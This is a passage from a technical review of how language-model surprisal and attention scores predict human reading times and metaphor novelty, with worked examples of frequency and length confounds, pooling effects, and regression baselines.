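The developers of Pythia published copies of the models saved during training, called checkpoints. Training took 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. Oh and colleagues used the checkpoints to trace when the larger models begin to fit readers less well.

An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token has a surprisal of roughly 15.6 bits, so a word split into three tokens has about 47 bits. Rare words therefore start with the highest surprisal only because they split into more tokens.

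During the first 256 training steps, models of all sizes mainly learned to predict common words. They then improved on rarer ones, and size made little difference until step 1,000. Up to that point, learning rare words also improved the fit to readers. From step 2,000 onward, larger models predicted rare words better than smaller ones, but the errors in predicting how long people read those words grew, most steeply for the larger models. The fit therefore peaked at around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens.

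Oh and Schuler confirmed the pattern on data they had not used to fit their regressions. Across ten reading-time measures from five corpora, model size and the amount of training again mattered most for the rarest fifth of words.

Other types of model learn in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformers, Mamba and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. In every case, the models' probabilities first came to resemble word frequencies. They then moved toward the probabilities of words given one preceding word, then two, and so on, while their resemblance to the simpler statistics declined, more so in larger models.

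### Metaphor ratings and frequency

In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) studied how novel people find a metaphor rather than how long they take to read it. They used novelty ratings of 15,155 metaphorical content words in English texts, such as "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced." They compared these ratings with word frequency and with surprisal from eight sizes of Pythia.

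Word frequency from wordfreq had a correlation of 0.66 with novelty, with rarer words rated as more novel. The correlation was 0.63 for frequency in Pythia's own training text. Surprisal had a lower correlation with novelty at every model size, falling from 0.45 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.31 for the largest (12 billion). Its correlation with training frequency also fell with size, from 0.61 to 0.44.

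They then followed the smallest model through 154 checkpoints. The last column of this table is a new calculation from their published figures, using the partial correlation formula given earlier.

| Training step | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and training frequency | Surprisal and novelty, frequency removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 512 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
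| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 143,000 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Surprisal agrees best with the ratings at step 128, but at that step it ranks the words almost exactly as word frequency does. Momen and Zarrieß therefore warn against treating the strong correlations of small or briefly trained models as evidence that predictability in context explains novelty. They also do not think larger models estimate predictability poorly.

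The partial correlations support the warning, since only 0.07 of the peak correlation remains after removing frequency. They are highest at around step 1,000, where the fit to reading times also peaks in regressions that include frequency. With frequencies from wordfreq, steps 512 and 1,000 are nearly tied. Removing frequency also narrows the gap between model sizes but doesn't close it, leaving a correlation of 0.11 for the fully trained smallest model and 0.05 for the largest. These remaining correlations are small, and they may still partly reflect frequency because the correction was linear on ranks.

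Word frequency could matter more for ratings of a metaphor's novelty than for reading times, because a rare word may make a metaphor seem fresh even if it barely slows the reader.

### Single words or short sequences

Reading times may reflect slightly more context than word frequency does. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times follow n-gram statistics, the probabilities of words given the one or two words before them. The eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word and need part of that time to prepare the next movement, so a reader may have recognised the previous word without having fully worked it into the meaning of the sentence.

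For each checkpoint of several model families, Michaelov and Levy calculated how strongly the model's surprisal correlates with reading times and with n-gram surprisal. They then tested whether these two correlations rise and fall together across checkpoints. For Pythia and gaze durations in GECO, the correlation between them was only 0.38 for single-word frequency, but 0.97 with one word of context and 0.96 with two. This suggests that nearby context matters as well as frequency. In Gemstone, another model family, the correlation was almost as high for frequency (0.98) as with one word of context (0.99).

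These high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise early in training and then fall will correlate strongly across checkpoints, even if neither affects the other. The underlying correlations with reading times were also not adjusted for word length or frequency.

Chinese data show that resemblance to n-grams cannot be the whole explanation. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Chinese model in five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and included word length and frequency in their regressions. The table shows how much surprisal from the models late in training improved the log-likelihood of total reading times. Higher numbers mean a better fit, but they are comparable only within a row.

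| Corpus | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (detective novel) | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| HKP (news reports) | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| MECO (encyclopedia-style texts) | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models fit the novel, GECO-CN, better, but the largest model fit the encyclopedia-style texts worst. During training, the largest model's surprisal moved away from n-gram statistics by the same amount in GECO-CN and HKP. Its fit fell at most 3% from its peak in GECO-CN, but 24% to 41% in HKP, depending on the reading-time measure. Zhu and colleagues could not explain the difference. GECO-CN is the only narrative among the three corpora, but it differs from the others in more than genre.

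### A change in the models' attention

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) offers an explanation based on how models use context. Early in training, some attention heads rapidly specialise. Some of these link words that depend on each other grammatically. Others, called induction heads, copy earlier sequences. If "B" followed "A" before, they make "B" more likely when "A" occurs again.

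Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which moved this transition to different points in training. In every corpus but MECO, three of the four, the peak in fit to reading times moved with it, so the peak does not depend on reaching 2 billion tokens.

To find the cause, they then switched off one attention head at a time. The results were inconsistent, and no correlation between a head's specialisation and its effect on fit remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Discouraging specialised heads during training had a clearer effect. In two-layer models, a penalty on grammatical heads generally improved the final fit, although some decline remained. A penalty on copying had mixed results.

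These experiments support the idea that models later learn uses of context that make them less like readers. But a penalty on specialised heads could also improve the fit by keeping a model's surprisal closer to frequency and n-gram statistics.

### Where the two explanations agree and differ

The first explanation is that large models predict upcoming words better than people do. Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to long-term memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model will expect "Tupelo", but many readers won't. They also attribute it to the models' near-perfect memory for the preceding text.

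The evidence on memory for context is mixed. Oh and Linzen cite studies in which limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to readers, but in Portillo López's Spanish data, shortening the context weakened the effect of surprisal.

The second explanation is that small models fit readers better because their surprisal stays close to word frequency, which affects readers independently of context. If so, small models' expectations in context may not be any more human-like.

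Both explanations can be true. When a large model learns to predict "Tupelo", its surprisal for that word follows both the word's frequency and most readers' expectations less closely. If readers rely on frequency when their memory or knowledge fails, a model that tracks frequency will resemble them for that reason.

Brain recordings do not settle the question. The N400 is an electrical response that peaks roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears and is stronger for unexpected words. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) reports that after the first 2 billion training tokens, larger and longer-trained models fit the N400 better but reading times worse. This counts against the idea that large models are less human-like in general. But *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*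 (2025) reports that larger models are worse at predicting fMRI data, which track blood flow in the brain.

A more direct test would place the same word in contexts that make it more or less predictable, which keeps its frequency and length constant. Small models should still fit readers better if their expectations are more human-like, but they should lose this advantage if it comes only from tracking frequency.

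*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on metaphors, using models from the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On ordinary texts, where the metaphorical words varied, surprisal from smaller models agreed better with people's judgments of novelty. Larger models did better on two sets of constructed sentences in which the same word appears in both a conventional and a novel metaphor. One set contains 104 such pairs written for a psychology experiment, and the other has 200 sentences written by GPT-4o.

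For metaphors, this reversal favors the frequency explanation. But the constructed sentences differ from ordinary text in other ways, and the GPT-4o sentences may suit language models particularly well.

No study appears to have made the same comparison for reading times across model sizes. Portillo López's regression comes close because it gives each word its own baseline, but it uses only one model. Repeating it with small and large models from the same family would show whether the small models still fit reading times better.

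Oh and Linzen propose another experiment, in which people read factual sentences, such as one saying that Elvis was born in Tupelo, and then report whether they already knew the facts. If large models fit poorly because they encode more facts than readers know, they should fit better for readers who already knew where Elvis was born. The frequency of "Tupelo" in ordinary text is the same for both groups, so frequency alone would not predict this difference.

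## Why sentence-level and token-level correlations differ

Word length looked like the main confound in sentence-level correlations, which are computed within each sentence and then averaged across sentences. Hollenstein and Beinborn also calculated token-level correlations, which treat all the tokens in a corpus as one list. Most of the token-level values are much lower. The BERT figures are for saliency.

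| Property | Corpus | Correlated with | Sentence level | Token level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | GECO | Readers | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Length | GECO | BERT | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Length | ZuCo | Readers | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Length | ZuCo | BERT | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Frequency | GECO | Readers | −0.36 | −0.25 |

The choice of level affects how serious a confound length appears to be. If length were the only link between readers and BERT, their expected agreement on GECO would be 0.45 at the sentence level, as calculated earlier, but 0.31 × 0.27 = 0.08 at the token level. A researcher who saw only the token-level figures might not control for length.

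The usual explanation is that sentences vary in length. Brandl and colleagues follow Hollenstein and Beinborn in reporting correlations at both levels, which they say lets them separate the effects of varying sentence length from the importance of individual words. This is correct, but it doesn't explain how sentence length affects the result, or why readers' correlation with length falls by more than half in GECO while their correlation with frequency falls by less than a third.

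### Shares shrink as sentences get longer

The words' shares of a sentence's reading time add up to 1, so the average share is 1 divided by the number of words. It is 0.20 in a five-word sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-word one. If the soup sentence had more words that took another 1,000 milliseconds to read, the share of "coriander" would drop from 0.32 to 0.19.

To see how this affects a correlation, suppose each word's share of importance is its number of letters divided by the total for the sentence. Sentence A has three words and 12 letters, and sentence B has six words and 48 letters.

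| Sentence | Word length | Share | Share × number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| A | 4 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| A | 6 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| B | 3 | 0.063 | 0.38 |
| B | 5 | 0.104 | 0.63 |
| B | 7 | 0.146 | 0.88 |
| B | 9 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| B | 11 | 0.229 | 1.38 |
| B | 13 | 0.271 | 1.63 |

The Spearman correlation between length and share is 1 within each sentence but only 0.37 across all nine words. The six-letter word in sentence A has half of its sentence's total, while the 13-letter word in sentence B has about a quarter, because sentence B's total is divided among six words.

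Multiplying each share by the number of words in its sentence makes the average 1 in both sentences and raises the pooled correlation to 0.82. The correlation stays below 1 because the words in B are longer on average (eight letters, compared with four in A), so a six-letter word in A would get a higher value than a seven-letter word in B. Multiplying by the sentence total instead would restore the original lengths and the perfect correlation. With real reading data, this would convert the shares back to milliseconds.

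Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data*, describe the same distinction in research on diet and exercise. The hours of a day always add up to 24, so it makes no difference whether a regression uses hours or shares of the day. Total calories vary from person to person, so a regression on shares of calories can give a very different answer from one on amounts, unless it also includes the total. Similarly, dividing all the reading times in a single sentence by their total cannot change their order, but in a corpus the totals vary between sentences, so dividing by them can change how words from different sentences rank.

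Brandl and colleagues' results fit this account. On film reviews, their frequency list had a correlation with reading times of 0.64 at sentence level and 0.66 at token level, compared with 0.63 and 0.62 for BERT's attention flow. On Wikipedia sentences, both correlations were only 0.05 lower at token level than at sentence level. They describe the reading data as total fixation times averaged over readers and don't mention normalizing them within each sentence. If they left the times in milliseconds, pooling should not have lowered the correlations much.

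Division by sentence totals does not explain why the correlation for frequency falls less than the one for length in GECO. This may be because many short sentences in a novel are dialogue, with interjections and names that are short but fairly rare. Such words get large shares because their sentences contain few other words, which weakens the correlation between length and share but strengthens the one between rarity and share.

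### When both quantities are shares

Dividing each word's reading time by the sentence total weakens the pooled correlation between reading time and word length, because word length is not divided by a sentence total. When readers' values and a model's values are both divided by their sentence totals, the pooled correlation between them can rise instead.

Suppose the readers' shares in a four-word sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model's are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The Spearman correlation is zero. It is also zero for an eight-word sentence that uses each of these pairs twice, with all values halved. But the correlation across all twelve words is 0.24, because words in the shorter sentence tend to have higher shares for both the readers and the model.

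Statisticians have known of this problem for a long time. As *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that if three unrelated quantities *x*, *y* and *z* vary by the same proportion, *x/z* and *y/z* have a correlation of about 0.5. Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, derive the corresponding result for subtraction. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, then:

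$$\text{corr}(X - Z,\; Y - Z) = \frac{\text{Var}(Z)}{\sqrt{(\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z))(\text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(Z))}}$$

The formula applies to shares because division becomes subtraction on a logarithmic scale. If $t$ is a word's reading time, $\bar{t}$ the average for its sentence and $n$ the number of words, then:

$$\log(\text{share}) = \log\frac{t}{\bar{t}} - \log n$$

The logarithms of a model's shares contain the same $-\log n$ term. So $Z$ is the logarithm of sentence length, while $X$ and $Y$ are how far the word stands out from its sentence for readers and for the model. If all three have equal variance, the readers' and model's log shares will have a correlation of 0.5 even when $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated. If $Z$ has twice the variance of the other two, the correlation is 0.67.

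Switching to rank correlation or using a larger corpus doesn't remove the false correlation that a shared quantity creates. In Fukutani and colleagues' simulations, rank correlations rose to around 0.5, like ordinary ones, and larger samples only made the estimate of the false correlation more precise. Holding the shared quantity constant with a partial correlation brought the correlation back to nearly zero. The researchers also found the effect in real measurements of gene activity. In one version of the data, subtracting one reference gene's measurement from all the others raised the average correlation between random pairs of genes from 0.02 to 0.59.

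This effect probably contributed to the high correlations for first-layer attention in Bensemann and colleagues' study, which pooled shares in this way.

### Comparisons between words in different sentences

Even without shares, pooling words from different sentences changes what a correlation measures. A correlation summarises, across pairs of words, whether the word with more of one property also has more of the other. In the example with sentences A and B, 18 of the 36 possible pairs combine words from different sentences. In a corpus of 1,000 ten-word sentences, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same sentence, so a token-level correlation depends almost entirely on comparisons between words from different sentences.

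Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, show how much this can matter in machine translation, where researchers test automatic quality scores by correlating them with human ratings. Each source text, or segment, has translations from many systems, so researchers can compute the correlation within segments or over all translations at once. One of several deliberately useless scores in the test used only the source text, so it was the same for every translation of that text. Its correlation with human ratings was zero within segments but 0.26 when pooled, because some texts are harder to translate than others. This pooled correlation was higher than the 0.15 for BLEU, a long-established measure that does compare translations.

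The choice of level has been unsettled in that field too. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the main annual competition traditionally averaged over segments, switched to pooling in 2021, and used both in 2022 along with a third method that groups translations by system. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compares twelve ways of computing the agreement, combining four groupings with three coefficients. Rankings of the automatic scores differed more when the grouping changed than when only the coefficient did.

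Pooling can even reverse a correlation. If the three words of sentence A have 2, 3 and 4 letters, and the six words of sentence B have 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, length and share still have a correlation of 1 within each sentence. But the pooled correlation is −0.35, because every word in B is longer than every word in A and has a smaller share.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a stylised version of the best-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women were admitted. Women had the higher admission rate in both faculties, 97% against 91% in one and 33% against 20% in the other, but a larger share of women had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. In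 Hollenstein and Beinborn's data, the correlations shrink without changing sign, but the cause is the same kind of difference between groups.

Kievit and colleagues mainly warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between individuals. For example, people who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Here, sentences take the place of people. A pooled correlation between importance scores and reading times does not show that the model and the readers rank the words within any one sentence alike. Close agreement within sentences also does not show that a high-scoring word will have a long reading time compared with words elsewhere in the book.

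### Short sentences and curved relationships

The sentence-level average gives every sentence the same weight, so the unstable correlations of short sentences count as much as the steadier ones of long sentences. In a corpus of one three-word sentence with a correlation of 1 and one twenty-word sentence with a correlation of 0.4, the average would be 0.70. Weighting the sentences by their number of words would give 0.48.

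In a large corpus, weighting sentences equally changes the result only if short sentences differ systematically from long ones. Brandl and colleagues found no clear sign of such a difference in ZuCo. Correlations fluctuated among short sentences but were otherwise stable across sentence lengths, at around 0.6 for film reviews and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Wikipedia. The novel in GECO has many more short sentences, so the weighting could matter more there.

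Rank correlations also don't show whether a relationship is linear, but for attention flow this made little difference within sentences. Brandl and colleagues report that BERT's attention flow had a within-sentence Pearson correlation of 0.62 with readers of film reviews and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.63. The gap was larger across all words, where the Pearson correlation was 0.54 and the Spearman correlation was 0.62.

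A word's share can rise linearly with its length within each sentence but not across a corpus, because the slope can differ between sentences. In sentence A, each extra letter adds 1/12 to a word's share, but in sentence B it adds only 1/48.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose a measure that avoids some of the problems of both levels. They take the differences in automatic score and human rating between every pair of translations of the same segment, then compute one Pearson correlation over all the pairs. The method never compares translations of different texts, and small segments cannot produce extreme correlations of their own, but it is more sensitive to a single extreme value than sentence-level averaging is.

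This measure gives 0.86 for sentences A and B, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary pooled Pearson correlation. The remaining gap comes from the sentences' different slopes. No study appears to have used this measure to compare importance scores with reading times.

### Pooled regressions in four languages

Morger and colleagues used both levels in one study, and their results look contradictory. Their correlations are averages over sentences. Their regressions predict readers' shares from several properties at once, and most sentences are too short to fit such a model, so they pooled all the words in each corpus. The table shows how much variance in readers' shares each set of predictors explained when the scores came from a single-language BERT.

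| Corpus | Words per sentence, mean (range) | Length and frequency | Saliency | Last-layer attention | Last-layer attention, length and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, GECO | 10.5 (1–69) | 14% | 28% | 59% | 72% |
| Dutch, GECO | 11.6 (1–60) | 16% | 27% | 51% | 64% |
| English, ZuCo | 19.5 (1–68) | 30% | 17% | 39% | 60% |
| German textbooks | 19.5 (5–51) | 41% | 17% | 43% | 77% |
| Russian sentences | 9.4 (5–13) | 49% | 8% | 9% | 52% |

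Saliency is among the scores that agree best with readers in the sentence-level correlations, but it comes last in the regressions. Last-layer attention, which comes last in the correlations, does about as well in the regressions as first-layer attention and attention flow. These three scores differ by at most four percentage points in any corpus.

For the token-level analysis, Morger and colleagues pooled the words, took logarithms of all the variables, and replaced rank correlations with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated occurrences of the same word. They suggest that saliency is less linearly related to readers' shares than the attention scores are. That may lower saliency's result, but it doesn't explain why last-layer attention catches up with the other two attention scores.

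For word length, pooling alone seems to account for most of the change. Hollenstein and Beinborn used rank correlations at both levels. For readers, their squared token-level correlations are 0.10 in GECO and 0.22 in ZuCo, while the squared sentence-level correlations are far higher, at 0.48 and 0.56. In Morger and colleagues' regressions, length alone explained 12% and 26% of the variance, which is close to the token-level figures. Squared rank correlations and explained variance are different quantities, but the similarity suggests that logarithms and the type of model made little difference here.

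Sentence length may explain the results for attention scores, though Morger and colleagues do not test this. Each word's share of reading time and the attention weights both shrink as sentences get longer, because the shares in a sentence add up to 1, as do the weights that a position in a transformer gives to the words it can attend to. If the attention scores keep that scale, they would predict larger shares for words in short sentences even if they contained no information about individual words. Saliency may depend less on sentence length, since Hollenstein and Beinborn's method adds up values over every masked word, and a longer sentence has more of these.

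Several features of the results fit this inference:

- The three attention scores rank words differently within a sentence but explain nearly the same amount of variance, as they would if their success came from something they have in common, such as sentence length.
- Attention explains the most in the novel, which has many short sentences and some very long ones, and the least in Russian, where every sentence has between 5 and 13 words. With multilingual BERT, Russian is also the only corpus in which saliency comes out ahead, with 13% against 10% or 11% for the attention scores.
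- In the English novel, last-layer attention explains 59% of the variance, length and frequency explain 14%, and all three together explain 72%. Since the separate figures almost add up, what attention contributes has little to do with how long or rare a word is.

Saliency's 28% and the 14% for length and frequency combine to 39%, so some of its success may also come from differences between sentences.

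Adding sentence length in words as a predictor would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the attention scores should lose most of their advantage in the novel and hardly change in Russian. Until someone runs that regression, the 59% is poor evidence that last-layer attention identifies the words readers dwell on.

### Which level answers which question

A sentence-level correlation is better for testing whether a model and human readers rank the words of a sentence in the same order. It compares words that share a context, and dividing the scores by the sentence total does not change it. Studies of importance scores have mostly tested this kind of agreement. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did the same for chatbot answers but computed each correlation over a whole answer instead of a sentence, which gives steadier values because an answer usually has more words.

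A token-level correlation suits questions about words across a whole corpus, such as whether long words generally take longer to read. For these questions, milliseconds are better than shares. An analysis that has to use shares should also account for sentence length.

Some questions are hard to answer without pooling words across sentences. For example, few sentences contain enough adjectives to rank, so Brandl and Hollenstein pooled words when they compared readers with attention separately for each word class. They warn that moving from sentence level to token level may have raised the correlations for people reading English as a second language. They also averaged over readers before computing these correlations, whereas their main results come from individual readers, so the level is not the only difference between the two sets of results.

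Reporting both levels makes such effects visible. If the pooled correlation between readers' shares and a model's scores is much higher than the sentence-level one, both probably vary with sentence length. A much lower pooled correlation suggests that only one of them varies with sentence length, or that their relationship differs from sentence to sentence. The level also matters when controlling for word length. In GECO, word length explains 12% of the variance in readers' shares in a pooled regression, but its correlation with those shares within sentences is 0.69. Removing the pooled effect could therefore leave much of word length's influence on how words rank within a sentence.

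## Controlling for length and frequency in a regression

The partial correlations above are rough estimates from published averages, and they control for at most two properties. A researcher with every word's reading time and score can instead use a regression, which controls for many properties at once. A regression pools words from different sentences, but it largely avoids the problem with shares if reading times stay in milliseconds and each sentence has its own intercept.

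### Two regressions and the gain between them

The standard test compares two regressions. The baseline predicts reading times without the importance score:

$$r_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ell_t + \beta_2 f_t + \beta_3 p_t + \beta_4 \ell_{t-1} + \beta_5 f_{t-1} + u_i + v_w + z_s + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $r_{it}$ is the time that reader $i$ spends on word $t$ of the text. The word's length is $\ell_t$, its frequency is $f_t$ (usually as unigram surprisal) and its position in the sentence is $p_t$. The terms $\ell_{t-1}$ and $f_{t-1}$ are the length and frequency of the preceding word. The terms $u_i$, $v_w$ and $z_s$ adjust for the reader, the word and the sentence, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The full regression adds the importance score $m$ of the word and of the one before it:

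$$r_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ell_t + \beta_2 f_t + \beta_3 p_t + \beta_4 \ell_{t-1} + \beta_5 f_{t-1} + \gamma_1 m_t + \gamma_2 m_{t-1} + u_i + v_w + z_s + \varepsilon_{it}$$

If the score contains information about reading times that the baseline lacks, the full regression should predict them better. The usual measure of the improvement is the average gain in log-likelihood over $N$ reading times:

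$$\Delta_{LL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ \log p_{\text{full}}(r_n) - \log p_{\text{baseline}}(r_n) \right]$$

A regression predicts a distribution of times for each word, and $p(r_n)$ is the probability density of the observed time under that distribution. Suppose a reader spends 300 milliseconds on "seasoned". The baseline predicts 250, the full regression predicts 280, and both have a standard deviation of 100. The gain for this word is (50² − 20²) / (2 × 100²) = 0.105, so the observed time is about 11% more probable under the full regression. The gain is negative for words on which the full regression does worse.

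In real data the average gain is much smaller, because single reading times are noisy. When Kiegeland and colleagues added contextual surprisal to a baseline of length and frequency, the gain for total reading time was about 0.003 per observation, making each observed time about 0.3% more probable on average.

Researchers should calculate the gain on held-out data, because any additional predictor, even a column of random numbers, improves the fit to the data used to estimate the coefficients. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) follows the usual procedure, with surprisal as the added predictor. It divides the data into ten parts, fits both regressions on nine and compares their predictions on the tenth. Kiegeland and colleagues instead hold out one whole text at a time. This is stricter, because otherwise the data used to fit the regressions may include other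 readers' times for the same words.

The gain also depends on the baseline. In *Comparison of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators*, Oh, Clark and Schuler (2022) found that the smallest GPT-2 fit reading times best, but their baseline didn't include frequency. A model whose surprisal followed frequency more closely could therefore have fit better for that reason alone. By contrast, *The Depth of a Prediction* controls for length, frequency, bigram predictability, final-layer surprisal and the model's uncertainty about the next word, along with properties of preceding words.

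Whatever the baseline contains, the added score gets no credit for variance that it shares with the baseline, which LMG would divide.

### Spillover and random effects

A difficult word can slow readers even after their eyes have moved on, an effect psychologists call spillover. If "seasoned" is hard to read, readers may spend extra time on the "with" that follows it. A regression that omits the preceding word's properties could attribute this extra time to "with" itself.

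Mielczarek and Kallmeyer estimated the size of surprisal's effect on reading time in *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*, a 2026 poster from Düsseldorf. When a word's surprisal was one standard deviation higher, readers took 8.1 milliseconds longer on that word, 4.7 longer on the next and 2.3 longer on the one after that.

Spillover terms cover only a fixed number of words, and adding more terms makes their effects hard to tell apart. Oh, Clark and Schuler therefore repeated their analysis with a continuous-time regression, the type Shain used to estimate how a word's effect fades.

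The terms $u_i$, $v_w$ and $z_s$ are random effects, which let the intercept vary between readers, words and sentences, on the assumption that these variations follow a normal distribution. A slow reader gets a higher intercept, and so does a word that takes everyone longer to read than its length and frequency predict. Slopes can vary too, for instance if an extra letter adds 20 milliseconds to one reader's reading time and 5 to another's.

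Random effects keep the regression from treating related observations as independent. If 50 people read a text of 2,000 words, there are 100,000 reading times but only 2,000 importance scores. Without random effects, a few unusual words could make a useless score look reliable, because all 50 people read the same words.

A random intercept for each word can also serve as a control by itself. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports one analysis with length and frequency as predictors and another that replaces them with an intercept for each distinct word. The intercept absorbs the effects of any property that stays the same across a word's occurrences, including nonlinear effects of length. But the regression pulls the intercepts of words with little data toward the average, so some of the effect of length and frequency can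 remain for a word that occurs only once. The paper's main result, stated in its title, also counts against the idea that readers' imperfect memory explains why frequency helps to predict reading times.

### Attention measures and word position

Mielczarek and Kallmeyer used this test to check whether attention patterns predict reading times beyond surprisal. They trained a model like GPT-2 medium on single sentences from Wikipedia and took reading times from the Provo corpus. Their outcome variable was go-past time, the time from when the eyes first enter a word until they move past it to the right, including any rereading of earlier words. The baseline contained frequency, length, surprisal and spillover terms, with random effects for readers, words, sentences, paragraphs and positions.

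They tested four measures of how a word's position in the transformer attends to earlier positions. These are not importance scores, since they describe the word that is attending and not how much a word matters to the output, but the test works the same way for both. The simplest measure is the average distance that attention reaches back:

$$\text{distance}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(i - j)$$

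$A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, adjusted for the vector norms that Kobayashi and colleagues showed to be important. If "with" gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to "seasoned" and 0.2 to "soup", the distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9. The other measures capture how spread out the attention is, how far it shifts from one word to the next, and how much it returns to words that have not recently received any.

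When Mielczarek and Kallmeyer computed each measure for every attention head and averaged the results, all four measures predicted longer go-past times. The effects were about 3 milliseconds per standard deviation, compared with 8 for surprisal and 23 for word length.

None of the measures remained significant once the baseline included the word's position in the sentence. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values ranged from 0.21 to 0.90, depending on the measure and on whether the baseline used position itself or its logarithm. Dividing the measures by a function of the number of available words also removed the effects.

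A likely reason is that the raw measures tend to grow along the sentence, since attention can reach back 19 positions from the twentieth word but only one from the second. The poster's subtitle says that position "masks" the contribution of attention, which assumes that the contribution is real. Mielczarek and Kallmeyer argue that position may reflect the growing demands on a reader's memory, so controlling for it could remove part of the effect being studied. The data fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one in which attention measures predict reading times only because they reflect the number of preceding words.

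Leaving a confound out of the baseline is the most obvious way for the test to fail. But length and frequency can still affect the result when the baseline includes both, because their effects may be nonlinear, the frequency counts contain errors, and the model, the frequency list and the eye-tracker divide text into different units.

### Curved effects

The term $\beta_1 \ell_t$ assumes that every additional letter adds the same amount of time. In this invented example, reading times and importance scores both depend on nothing but length, and both rise more steeply for longer words:

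| Length | Reading time (ms) | Straight-line prediction | Error | Score | Straight-line prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 92 | 16 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 132 | 140 | −8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 172 | 188 | −16 | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 228 | 236 | −8 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 300 | 284 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A straight line through word length accounts for 96% of the variation in both reading time and score. But the errors from the two fits have exactly the same pattern, so the partial correlation between reading time and score is 1. A regression of reading time on score with a linear term for length would therefore attribute the remaining 4% of the variation to the score.

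The remedy is to let the regression estimate the shape of each effect. Kiegeland and colleagues and Hopton and colleagues both use splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces joined end to end. Both limit each curve to six components to keep it from fitting noise, and Kiegeland and colleagues also penalise curves that bend too much. In the example above, a spline would leave almost nothing for the score to explain.

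Fitting separate curves for length and frequency still treats their effects as additive. In the corpus of Spanish stories described earlier, length affected skipping less for frequent words than for rare ones, so a good baseline may also need an interaction between length and frequency.

### Errors in the frequency measure

Any word count, such as one from Wikipedia or film subtitles, only approximates how often a particular reader has encountered a word, so controlling for it removes only part of the confound's influence.

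The size of the problem depends on the measure's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the property it is supposed to measure. Suppose reading times and model scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with true frequency (with the sign reversed, so that rare words score high) and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A frequency count with a reliability of 0.8 has a correlation of √0.8 = 0.894 with true frequency, and therefore one of 0.7 × 0.894 = 0.626 with both reading times and scores. Controlling for the count gives:

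$$\frac{0.49 - 0.626^2}{1 - 0.626^2} = \frac{0.49 - 0.392}{1 - 0.392} \approx 0.16$$

With a perfect measure of frequency, the partial correlation would be zero. If the measure's reliability is 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.09, and if it is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.32. Noise in the reading times or the scores cannot produce a false partial correlation in this way.

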